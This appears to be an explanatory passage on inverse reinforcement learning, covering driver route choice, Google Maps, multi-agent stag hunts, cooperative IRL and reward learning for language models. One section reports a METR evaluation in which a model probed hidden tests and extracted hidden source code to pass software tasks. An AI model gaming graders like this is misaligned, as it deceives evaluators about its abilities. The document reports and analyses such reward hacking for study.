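If drivers pay fewer tolls than the model predicts, the weight on tolls goes down. Learning stops when the model's averages match the drivers', so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the resulting behaviour too.

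### What a toll is worth

Suppose 73% of drivers choose a toll road that saves 10 minutes over a free road. The odds are 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the toll road's reward is 1 higher. That gives one equation for two unknowns:

10 × (cost of a minute) − (cost of the toll) = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy it, and they disagree about other choices:

| Cost of a minute | Cost of the toll | Toll in minutes | Drivers who would pay to save 3 minutes |
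| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6.7 | 25% |

In a second comparison, between two free roads whose travel times differ by 10 minutes, 88% of drivers choose the faster one. The odds are 7.3 and the difference in reward is about 2, so each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2. The toll then lowers it by 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, as much as five extra minutes.

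The learning rule would still have produced weights from the first comparison alone. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that half the drivers take each road, for an average of 0.5 tolls and 5 extra minutes. Real drivers average 0.73 tolls and 2.7 extra minutes, so the rule raises the weight on tolls and lowers the weight on minutes by ten times as much. The model matches the 73% of drivers who take the toll road when each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.099 and a toll raises it by 0.01, which would mean that drivers slightly prefer to pay a toll.

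Those weights predict that only 73% of drivers would take the faster of the two free roads. When the second comparison is added, the rule raises the penalty for each minute of travel. The predicted share of drivers on the toll road is then too high, so the rule also raises the penalty for tolls. The penalties eventually reach 0.2 for a minute and 1 for tolls.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

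The reward's 22 features counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. Each destination poses a different planning problem, but the researchers assumed the same weights for all of them, so they could learn from all the trips at once. To save computation, they compared each trip only with other reasonably good routes.

Each model then had to predict a route from its start and end:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
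| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning searches for weights that make the demonstrated route clearly better than every alternative. It works poorly when drivers are inconsistent, because such weights may not exist.

The turn-by-turn model applies the exponential formula at each junction instead of to whole routes. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them start on the same road. The first junction then has two equally good options, so the model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. These percentages may differ for the return trip. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

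Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences at all. Maximum entropy beat that baseline by 9.9 percentage points, and the turn-by-turn model, which also learned preferences, beat it by 7.6. The baseline was also fairly weak, since it used the speed of each road but not the traffic at the time.

### The worldwide road network

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the same ideas to a road graph with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all from a two-week period. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, with their identities removed.

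At this scale, learning a reward is more practical than learning a policy, because the same reward function works for every destination, whereas a policy has to specify which way to turn for each one. Google can calculate the reward of every link once, store the results and use an ordinary route-finding program to answer each request.

Training is harder, because every update to the weights requires new predictions of where drivers would go. Maximum entropy sums over every possible route, including those with loops, and this sum can grow without limit. Suppose every junction offers two ways on and every segment has a reward of −0.5. Adding a segment doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61. The total weight of routes of a given length is therefore 1.21 times that of routes one segment shorter, and the sum diverges. It converges in this example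 only if each segment's reward is below −ln 2, about −0.69. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when rewards came close to zero, and managed it by choosing their settings carefully.

Barnes and colleagues' own algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, considers all the options only for the next H steps. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver follows the single best route, which takes little computation to find. The algorithm becomes maximum margin planning when H is 0, the turn-by-turn model when H is 1, and maximum entropy when H has no limit. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, paying close attention to the next few turns and keeping a rough idea of the rest.

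Merging and splitting nodes to make the graph more compact sped up training by another factor of 2.7, with almost no effect on accuracy. Training the final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of processor time across many graphics processors.

### Where the gain came from

The main measure was the share of trips in which the driver's route matched the model's best route exactly. Worldwide, the existing method, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns, matched 42.8% of car trips. The learned reward matched 49.6%. Google reports this gain of about 6.8 percentage points as a relative improvement of 15.9%. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

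For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) calls this gain global too, but the results come only from the nine metropolitan areas used for experiments.

The same nine areas show which parts of the method mattered for cars:

| Reward | Exact matches |
| --- | --- |
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
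| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on features | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| A separate number for each link | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate numbers | 50.3% |

The last four rows all use the new algorithm. With the reward in the last row, maximum entropy scored 50.1%, so the choice of algorithm made far less difference than the form of the reward. The researchers call their algorithm's lead significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. (They consider these estimates conservative.)

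The separate numbers for each road segment often corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google had marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, and sent drivers on a long detour. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment because so many people drove through. The adjustment is useful, but it isn't a preference that the model could apply to other roads, and a new road would have no trips from which to learn its own number. The model also learned separate rewards for each region, and these did worse when the researchers tried them in other regions.

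### What a matching route means

An exact match shows that the model picked the route somebody took, not that the route was good. The driver may not have known of a better one, and Barnes and colleagues expect that, even after filtering, their model learned some rewards that don't reflect what people want.

The drivers were also using navigation, so many were probably following a route Google had suggested. This would favour the existing method in the comparison, which makes the learned reward's lead more impressive. But it also means the demonstrations partly reflected Google's earlier choices.

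A mismatch isn't always a failure either. The measure counts a route as wrong if it differs by a single segment. And if 73% of drivers prefer the toll road, a program that always suggests the toll road can't match more than 73% of them. (Such a program no longer matches the drivers' average features, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover it.)

Better evidence would come from asking drivers or measuring how their trips went. Barnes reports that the model gave users "intuitive wins" in live experiments, but gives no figures. Neither drivers' answers nor trip measurements would reflect the effects on people who live along a shortcut, because their interests aren't part of the driver's reward unless the driver cares about them.

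### What choices reveal under the model

If we assume the demonstrator is optimal, even a reward of zero everywhere fits the behavior. The maximum entropy model uses how often people pick each option, so it rules out the zero reward unless they choose at random. Many other rewards still fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the logarithm of each action's probability is always one of them, and that finding it requires no planning. In the toll example, this reward is −0.31 for the toll road and −1.31 for the free road. It reproduces the choice probabilities exactly but has no separate weights for minutes and tolls, so it can't predict what drivers would do if the toll doubled.

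All the other rewards that fit have the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γ × (expected c(s'))

where π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, s' is the next state and c is any function of the state. The terms in c are potential-based shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged here for the same reason as before. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, use the same formula for tasks with a time limit and rewards that change over time.

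If rewards aren't discounted, adding 5 to the reward of every road into a town and subtracting 5 from every road out leaves the total for any route through the town unchanged. The totals for routes that start or end there change by the same amount as those of all their alternatives. A model with a separate reward for each road can represent this change, but a model that weights only minutes and tolls can't, which is why two comparisons were enough to find its weights.

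Every reward that fits gives the same difference in return between any two policies on the existing map, so the ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies there, but it matters when the map changes. If someone builds a new road into the town and calculates its reward from its minutes and tolls, that reward won't include the extra 5 that the old roads have, and the model will wrongly avoid the new road. The 2025 classification paper resolves the ambiguity by fixing the average reward of the actions in each state, or the reward of one reference action such as doing nothing. Shehab and colleagues instead choose, for example, the reward that changes least often over time. Both approaches require the designer to supply the extra assumption.

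We also can't learn from drivers' choices about situations that no driver faced. If no trip in the data had a ferry as an option, any reward for ferries fits the data. If drivers could have taken a ferry on 1,000 trips but never did, the probability of choosing it is likely below 0.3%. Its reward must then be at least 5.8 lower than that of the alternatives combined, but the data don't show how much lower.

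### When people don't choose that way

All these results assume that people choose according to the exponential formula. Suppose that the toll road has two exits a few metres apart, and that the program counts them as two routes. Drivers don't care which exit they use and still choose the toll road 73% of the time. The odds of 2.7 are now split between two routes, giving 1.35 for each, so the program infers a difference in reward of only 0.3 instead of 1. With each minute of driving counted as 0.2, it estimates the toll at 1.7, equivalent to 8.5 minutes. On a similar toll road with a single exit, it would predict that 57% of drivers pay, when 73% would.

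This fits Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. How much the error matters depends on what the reward is used for. Suggesting a route requires only that the best one score highest. In the Google study, the turn-by-turn model, maximum entropy and the new algorithm make different assumptions about how people choose, yet with the same learned features they matched between 45.2% and 45.5% of car trips. Setting a toll depends on the sizes of the weights, so a mistake like the one with the exits would matter more.

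A good fit doesn't prove that people choose as the model assumes. If the reward can take any form, setting it to the logarithm of the observed probabilities will fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. A restricted reward is easier to test. The weights of 0.2 and 1, for example, predict that drivers will split evenly when a toll road saves five minutes. If 65% of them paid the toll, some part of the model would be wrong, whereas a model with a separate reward for each road could be adjusted to fit.

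More data doesn't correct a wrong assumption either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Four times as many trips should therefore roughly halve the typical error. Their measure of error ignores changes in the weights that can't be detected from the data, such as raising the penalty per minute by 0.1 and the penalty for the toll by 1 when only the first comparison is available.

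The result holds even when no reward of the assumed form explains the demonstrator. But the error is then the estimate's distance from the best-fitting weights, which may differ from the demonstrator's own. With the two exits, more trips would move the estimate toward 8.5 minutes, although drivers value the toll at five.

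## Inferring rewards when several agents act

In the route models, a driver's reward doesn't depend on which roads other drivers take, but in many games the best action depends on what others do. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

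| Reward to one hunter | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average, so it is worth choosing only if p is at least 0.75. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria. Agents that start by choosing at random will tend towards hunting hare, because hunting stag earns them only 2 on average.

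A designer can lower the required probability to (3 − b)/4 by adding a bonus b for choosing stag. A bonus of 1 lowers it to 0.5. With a bonus above 3, stag is best whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium.

A shared reward does less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent would get 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. Hunting stag becomes worthwhile when the probability that the other agent does so reaches 0.375, but if both hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch alone, even with the shared reward.

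### Finding an incentive by watching a stag hunter

Arai, Suzuki and Okita (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Multiagent System*, used IRL to find incentives that lead agents to the better equilibrium. In their stag hunt, the payoffs were 100 for each agent if they caught the stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 10 for a rabbit. In a single round, hunting the stag would be worthwhile even if the partner did so only 10% of the time.

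But Arai and colleagues spread the hunt over many steps. Two agents move along a row of 16 cells, with the rabbit on one cell and the stag on another. An agent catches an animal by staying on its cell for one more step, but both agents have to do this at the same time to catch the stag. Agents that learned from the original payoffs didn't catch the stag.

The researchers then wrote a program that always walks to the stag and waits there. They recorded it alongside a partner that moved at random, and used Ng and Russell's linear program to infer a reward for each state. Finally, they trained agents on the inferred rewards. The results depended on λ, the program's penalty on rewards:

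| λ | States with a reward | Success at catching the stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | 1 | 0% |
| 34 | 2 | 100% |
| 7.05 to 23 | 3 to 5 | 100% |
| 2.05 | 10 | 99% |
| 1.05 | 12 | 97% |
| 0 | 20 | 94% |

At λ = 39, the only state with a reward had the agent at the stag and its partner at the rabbit. Agents trained on that reward always learned to catch the rabbit. Rewarding one more state raised success to 100%.

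The stag-hunting program had no reward of its own, so IRL had no true reward to find. The method turned behaviour that the researchers already wanted into a reward for that behaviour. The inferred reward differs from the game's payoffs because, at every λ, it rewards waiting at the stag while the partner is at the rabbit, which the original game does not reward. In this respect, it resembles a large bonus for choosing stag.

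### Two games that fit the same hunt

Suppose an observer sees two agents hunt stag together every time. This fits the original payoffs, but it also fits a game with a bonus of 4 for choosing stag:

| Outcome for one agent | Original game | Bonus of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 8 |
| Hunts stag alone | 0 | 4 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

If one agent switched to hare, the other would switch too in the original game, but would keep hunting stag in the game with the bonus. Neither agent ever switched, so the observer can't tell which game they are playing.

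*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies this problem in Markov games, where all the agents' actions affect the state and each agent has its own reward function. It first defines the feasible rewards as those that make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this requires only that an agent whose partner hunts stag earns at least as much from stag as from hare. The rewards when the partner hunts hare can be anything.

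In one of their examples, each agent gets 2 for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, −1 for hunting stag alone and −10 if both hunt hare. Hunting stag together is still an equilibrium and hunting hare together no longer is, but one agent hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium. A designer who trained new agents on this reward could therefore end up with a pair that never catches a stag.

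A single agent's behaviour also fits many rewards, but all optimal policies for a given reward have the same return. With several agents, equilibria of the same game can have different returns, so it matters which equilibrium the agents reach.

One remedy would be to accept only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the original game. If an observer knew that hunting hare together was also an equilibrium, they could rule out any bonus above 3. But an observer normally sees only one equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general Markov games.

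### What noisy behaviour adds

Their main remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for varied behaviour. An agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(average reward of the action / τ)

where τ is the agent's noise level and the average is over what the partner might do. This is the maximum entropy formula from the route models, applied to each agent in turn. Both agents now hunt hare some of the time, so their behaviour also depends on the rewards for those outcomes.

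Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt that pays each agent 3 for stag together, 1 for hare together and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and agent 2 does so 89% of the time, which fits noise levels of 2 and 1. Let x be how much more an agent earns from stag than from hare when its partner hunts stag, and y the same difference when its partner hunts hare. The two frequencies give

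0.89x + 0.11y = 2 × ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 2.53

0.78x + 0.22y = 1 × ln(0.89 / 0.11) = 2.09

so x is about 3 and y about −1, as in the real game. This rules out the large bonus, which would make y positive. It doesn't give the four rewards themselves, only these two differences.

Even this much requires the observer to know both noise levels, and the agents to have the same payoffs but different noise levels. If they were equally noisy and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical. If their payoffs differed, each agent would provide one equation for two unknowns. In general, an agent's behaviour reveals only each action's reward averaged over what the other agents do.

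Freihaut and Ramponi also say that regularisation guarantees a unique equilibrium, but in the stag hunt this is true only with enough noise. With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3 and τ = 1, there is one equilibrium, in which each agent hunts stag about 6% of the time. With τ = 0.25 there are three, in which each agent hunts stag 97% of the time, 87% of the time or almost never.

Estimating rewards this way can also take a lot of data. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of agents. It also grows with the inverse fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so halving that probability makes the bound sixteen times larger.

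The reward can be identified up to a constant in games where one agent's gain is the other's loss and each reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. But in a one-round game of this kind, an agent's best action never depends on what the other does, so the difficulty of the stag hunt doesn't arise. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives other conditions for identifying rewards when agents have opposed interests and behave noisily.

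### Learning about a partner by changing one's own policy

An observer who is also one of the players can test the other agent. Suppose a leader announces how often it will hunt stag, and a follower with τ = 1 responds. If the leader hunts stag 90% of the time, then under the original payoffs hunting stag is better for the follower by an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Under another possible reward, hunting stag is better by 0.6 whatever the leader does.

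| Leader hunts stag | Follower hunts stag (original payoffs) | Follower hunts stag (constant advantage) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| 80% of the time | 55% | 65% |
| Never | 5% | 65% |

A leader that stays at 90% can't tell these rewards apart however long it watches, but can easily do so by switching to hare for a while.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove that this kind of ambiguity can affect the leader's results. In some games, no method based on observing only one fixed pair of policies can guarantee the leader a nearly optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore re-estimates the follower's reward after every response, then picks the leader policy whose response should reveal most about what is still uncertain. After an initial exploration phase, the loss from acting on the estimate shrinks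 roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of further rounds, so four times as many rounds should halve the loss. No method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

The algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative over 50 runs of a simulation in which rangers choose patrols and a poacher responds. The alternatives included methods that learned from rangers and poachers already playing an equilibrium.

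The guarantee covers only one-round games played repeatedly. The initial exploration can be very long, because the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and with how closely the follower pursues them. The guarantee also counts only the loss of the final policy, although patrols chosen for their information might protect few animals during exploration. The method assumes that the poacher responds to each patrol without trying to mislead the rangers. A poacher who knew that the rangers were learning might avoid his favourite area until they had finished.

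### Four traffic signals

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues inferred rewards for four simulated traffic signals (*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2010). Each signal chooses which of four sets of directions gets a green light, and observes whether the traffic in each set is low, medium or high. One signal has 3⁴ = 81 states, but the four together have about 43 million, too many for a single linear program. The researchers therefore inferred a separate reward for each signal and had a central controller maximise the total.

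The demonstrations came from hand-written priority lists, which gave the green light to heavy traffic in the most important direction, then to the next, and so on. The learned policy matched the lists in more states as the number of examples grew to about 8,000, then began to differ from them. In a test with 16,000 examples, the number of waiting cars rose sharply over time under the priority lists but stayed nearly constant under the learned policy.

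Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their method learned the correct reward and then improved on the demonstrator. But the priority lists, like Arai and colleagues' stag hunter, weren't maximising a reward, so there was no correct reward to compare the inferred one with. The linear program also allows only rewards that make the demonstrated choices optimal, so it is unclear why a controller maximising the inferred reward would depart from them.

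The improvement may have come from the controller choosing its actions at random, with better ones more likely. This gave every direction a turn, whereas the priority lists let cars pile up in the less important directions. Comparing the controller with one that chose randomly without an inferred reward would show how much the reward contributed.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

The demonstrators so far have acted as if nobody was learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats learning a reward as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates those probabilities as it watches the person. It tries to maximise the person's reward without adopting the person's desires as its own,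 so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee rather than get some for itself.

The best demonstration for teaching can differ from the best performance of the task, because the person gains from what the robot does later. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, without further guidance.

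Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The person's best immediate choice is to make two staples. If the robot sees this and assumes that the person always does what is best at the time, it infers only that θ is below 0.5. It then acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

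| Person makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 but gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Making one of each leads to a total reward of 51 whatever θ is, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ) and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that knows this will still make 50 of each when it sees the person make one of each, so neither the person nor the robot has a reason to change.

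Teaching has a large benefit for a person who is nearly indifferent, but most people in this example aren't. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a grid. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of an episode, and the robot inferred a reward by maximum entropy IRL. In the second half, the robot acted alone from a random starting point. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known place on the grid.

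An expert demonstration collected as much reward as possible. In one example, the expert demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration gave up some reward to bring its feature totals closer to those the robot would expect under the true reward. In the same example, the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas.

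The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn rewards. With both 3 and 10 features, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward more accurately after instructive demonstrations. In another test, the robot did best when it expected the person to be moderately noisy. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and too many rewards fitted the same path if it expected perfect behaviour.

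This shows that IRL can learn more from a good teacher, but not that people teach this way, because the simulated person calculated each demonstration from detailed knowledge of how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the robot, which would break the usual assumption that demonstrators simply perform the task as well as they can.

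Calculating the best joint behaviour is also difficult. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person knows the reward. This let them solve larger problems, in which the person again taught and the robot interpreted their actions as teaching.

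### Instructions and descriptions

A person can also tell a robot what to do, or tell it what is valuable. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this choice with an expert who advises someone picking mushrooms. The expert sees only the first patch, speaks once, and wants the listener to do well both there and in later patches. The expert can give either an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2".

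For example, suppose green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, and spots add 1. The first patch has a red mushroom with spots, a plain red one and a plain blue one. Each later patch has one plain mushroom of each colour. If the expert says to pick the spotted red mushroom, the listener earns 1 in the first patch but has to guess in the later ones, where it earns 0 on average. If the expert says that green is worth 2, the listener has to guess in the first patch, where it earns −0.33 on average, but it earns 2 in every later one.

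| Patches in total | Instruction | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.67 |

The simulations used nine kinds of mushroom in patches of three and produced the same pattern. Instructions worked best when only the first patch mattered, but with more than two patches, the simulated experts used only descriptions.

A listener can also infer more than the expert says. If the expert says to pick the spotted red mushroom when a plain red one is available, spots are probably good. Sumers and colleagues model this as inverse reward design, with the expert's words in place of a written reward.

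This works badly if the listener misjudges how many patches the expert had in mind. An expert who cares only about the first patch may exaggerate and say that spots are worth 2. A listener who thinks the advice is meant for many patches may conclude that spots matter more than colour, and later pick a spotted blue mushroom. In the simulations, listeners that assumed too many patches did worse than those that took the words literally. Sumers and colleagues address this by having the listener infer the number of patches along with the reward, which makes its conclusions more cautious.

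Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) followed this up with an online experiment in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They report that the model predicted how people chose their words, and that the listener recovered the reward functions behind those words. Combining this listener with ordinary reinforcement learning also sped up learning. The model assumes that the expert wants only what is best for the listener, but an expert with other interests might have reason to mislead, as in cheap talk.

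### Can IRL find a reward for a chosen protocol?

Designers have changed how agents communicate by writing rewards by hand, such as the penalty for each symbol and the reward for influence. IRL might instead infer a reward from recordings of agents that already communicate in the desired way, and that reward could be used to train other agents to do the same. A search of arXiv found no study that does this, but it didn't cover research on dialogue systems, which may include one.

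*Joining the Conversation* (2023), the closest result, studies an agent that has to learn a team's existing language. Its model of the speaker resembles IRL, but the messages depend on a hidden path the speaker wants the listener to take, rather than on a hidden reward function.

In other studies, agents copy the protocol directly. In *Learning Translations* (2024), an agent joining a community learns the community's protocol from recorded data. In *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023), new agents imitate several expert speakers or listeners at once. Some learn by REINFORCE, but their reward for matching the experts' symbols is hand-written. *CoLA* (2026) uses demonstrations by a scripted team to train robots that exchange messages, with no reward function.

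The signalling game with two items and two symbols shows why inferring such a reward would be hard. A designer who wants X to mean A could give the speaker a bonus for sending X when it sees A. But if the agents have already settled on the reverse code, a speaker that sees A and switches to X makes the listener answer B. The speaker then gains the bonus but loses the reward of 1 for a right answer. As in the stag hunt, a small bonus leaves the unwanted equilibrium in place, and here the bonus must exceed 1 to remove it.

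An observer who only sees the agents use X for A can't tell whether there is a bonus or how large it is. Their behaviour would even fit a penalty of up to 1 for sending X, because a speaker that switched to Y on its own would lose the full reward for a correct answer.

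## Learning a reward for language models from examples

A language model fits the definition of an agent. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the reward function is missing. A program can check a mathematics solution by comparing the final answer with a known one, and can check code by running tests. But we have no formula for how helpful a reply to a worried student is, or for whether an answer suits a child.

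### A grader that a model got around

Even when a program grades the work, the grade is only a proxy reward. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

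METR wanted to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither number robust. (OpenAI had to approve the report, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

This was an evaluation, so the cheating didn't change the model. If the same tests had supplied the reward in training, the model would have become more likely to repeat each successful exploit, as with any rewarded action. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews many such cases and reports that harder-to-exploit tests reduce the problem, but that nobody has found a remedy that keeps working as models become more capable.

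### Copying answers, comparing them or inferring a reward

Designers can instead start from examples of good answers or from people's opinions of answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration pairs the question with a good answer, here a polite apology with a new deadline. Preference data add a worse answer, such as "Just say you were busy", and record which of the two a person preferred.

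| Method | Data | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | A policy |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Choices between answers | A reward, then a policy |
| IRL | Demonstrations | A reward, usually along with a policy |

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrated answers more probable. It doesn't produce a separate reward function that the designer could inspect or use elsewhere.

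RLHF first fits a reward function r to people's choices. It usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the maximum entropy formula for a driver choosing between two routes. So if 73% of people prefer the polite answer to the blunt one, the polite answer's reward is again 1 higher.

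Reinforcement learning then trains the model to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure from the influence reward. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the polite answer 20% of the time and the blunt one 80%, and the rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the polite answer's share rises to 40%, and with β at 0.1 it rises to 99.98%. A small β therefore lets the model pursue the reward almost without restraint, including any mistakes in it.

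Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship in reverse. It treats β times the change in an answer's log-probability as that answer's reward and fits the policy directly to the choices. This avoids the reinforcement learning step but again leaves no separate reward function.

Preference data show which of two answers is better even when both are poor, and the person choosing doesn't have to be able to write a good one. Demonstrations show good answers, but not what the expert would have rejected. Zeng and colleagues add that demonstrations usually cost more to collect. They also report that models trained on both kinds of data tend to do better than models that only copy demonstrations, partly because a reward can lead a model to good answers that nobody demonstrated.

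Inferring a reward from demonstrations alone requires choosing what to compare them with. Recent methods often use the model's own answers, on the assumption that the expert's are better. People then don't have to judge pairs of answers, but the assumption is wrong whenever the model's answer is just as good.

### How PARED builds its reward

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, present a method of this kind called PARED. It works as follows:

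1. An expert answers a set of prompts. In the main experiment the expert is another language model, GPT-5.1, which answers 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children.
2. The model in training answers the same prompts.
3. The program turns each answer into eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a third language model supplies. One is the answer's length, and the other five are the shares of five topics, which a statistical method finds from the words in the answers.
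4. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's. It is a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, and it sees only the eight numbers, their squares and their products.
5. The reward for an answer is ln D, where D is the discriminator's probability that the expert wrote it.

Each audience has its own discriminator, so harmlessness can count for more in answers to children, for example. The designer can use the reward for reranking, where the model writes several answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward. The designer can also use it to train the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

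### Updating the reward and the policy in turn

Suppose the only feature is whether the answer to a dangerous question suggests a safer alternative. The expert's answers do this 80% of the time and the model's 20%. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of answers from each, an answer with a suggestion is the expert's with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, so its reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22. An answer without one is the expert's with probability 0.2, so its reward is ln 0.2 = −1.61.

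As the model changes, the same calculation gives different rewards:

| Model's answers with a suggestion | Reward with a suggestion | Reward without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 50% | −0.49 | −1.25 |
| 80% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 100% | −0.81 | 0 |

If the designer froze the reward in the first row, the model would earn the most by always adding a suggestion, which the expert doesn't always do. If the discriminator keeps learning from the model's latest answers, the incentive to add suggestions disappears when 80% of those answers include one, and reverses above that. The method is called adversarial because the discriminator learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's while the model learns to make that harder. Ho and Ermon introduced it for control tasks in 2016 under the name generative adversarial imitation learning.

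With PARED's features, the discriminator can do no better than chance once the learner's averages of the features, their squares and their products match the expert's. This extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which compared only the averages of the features.

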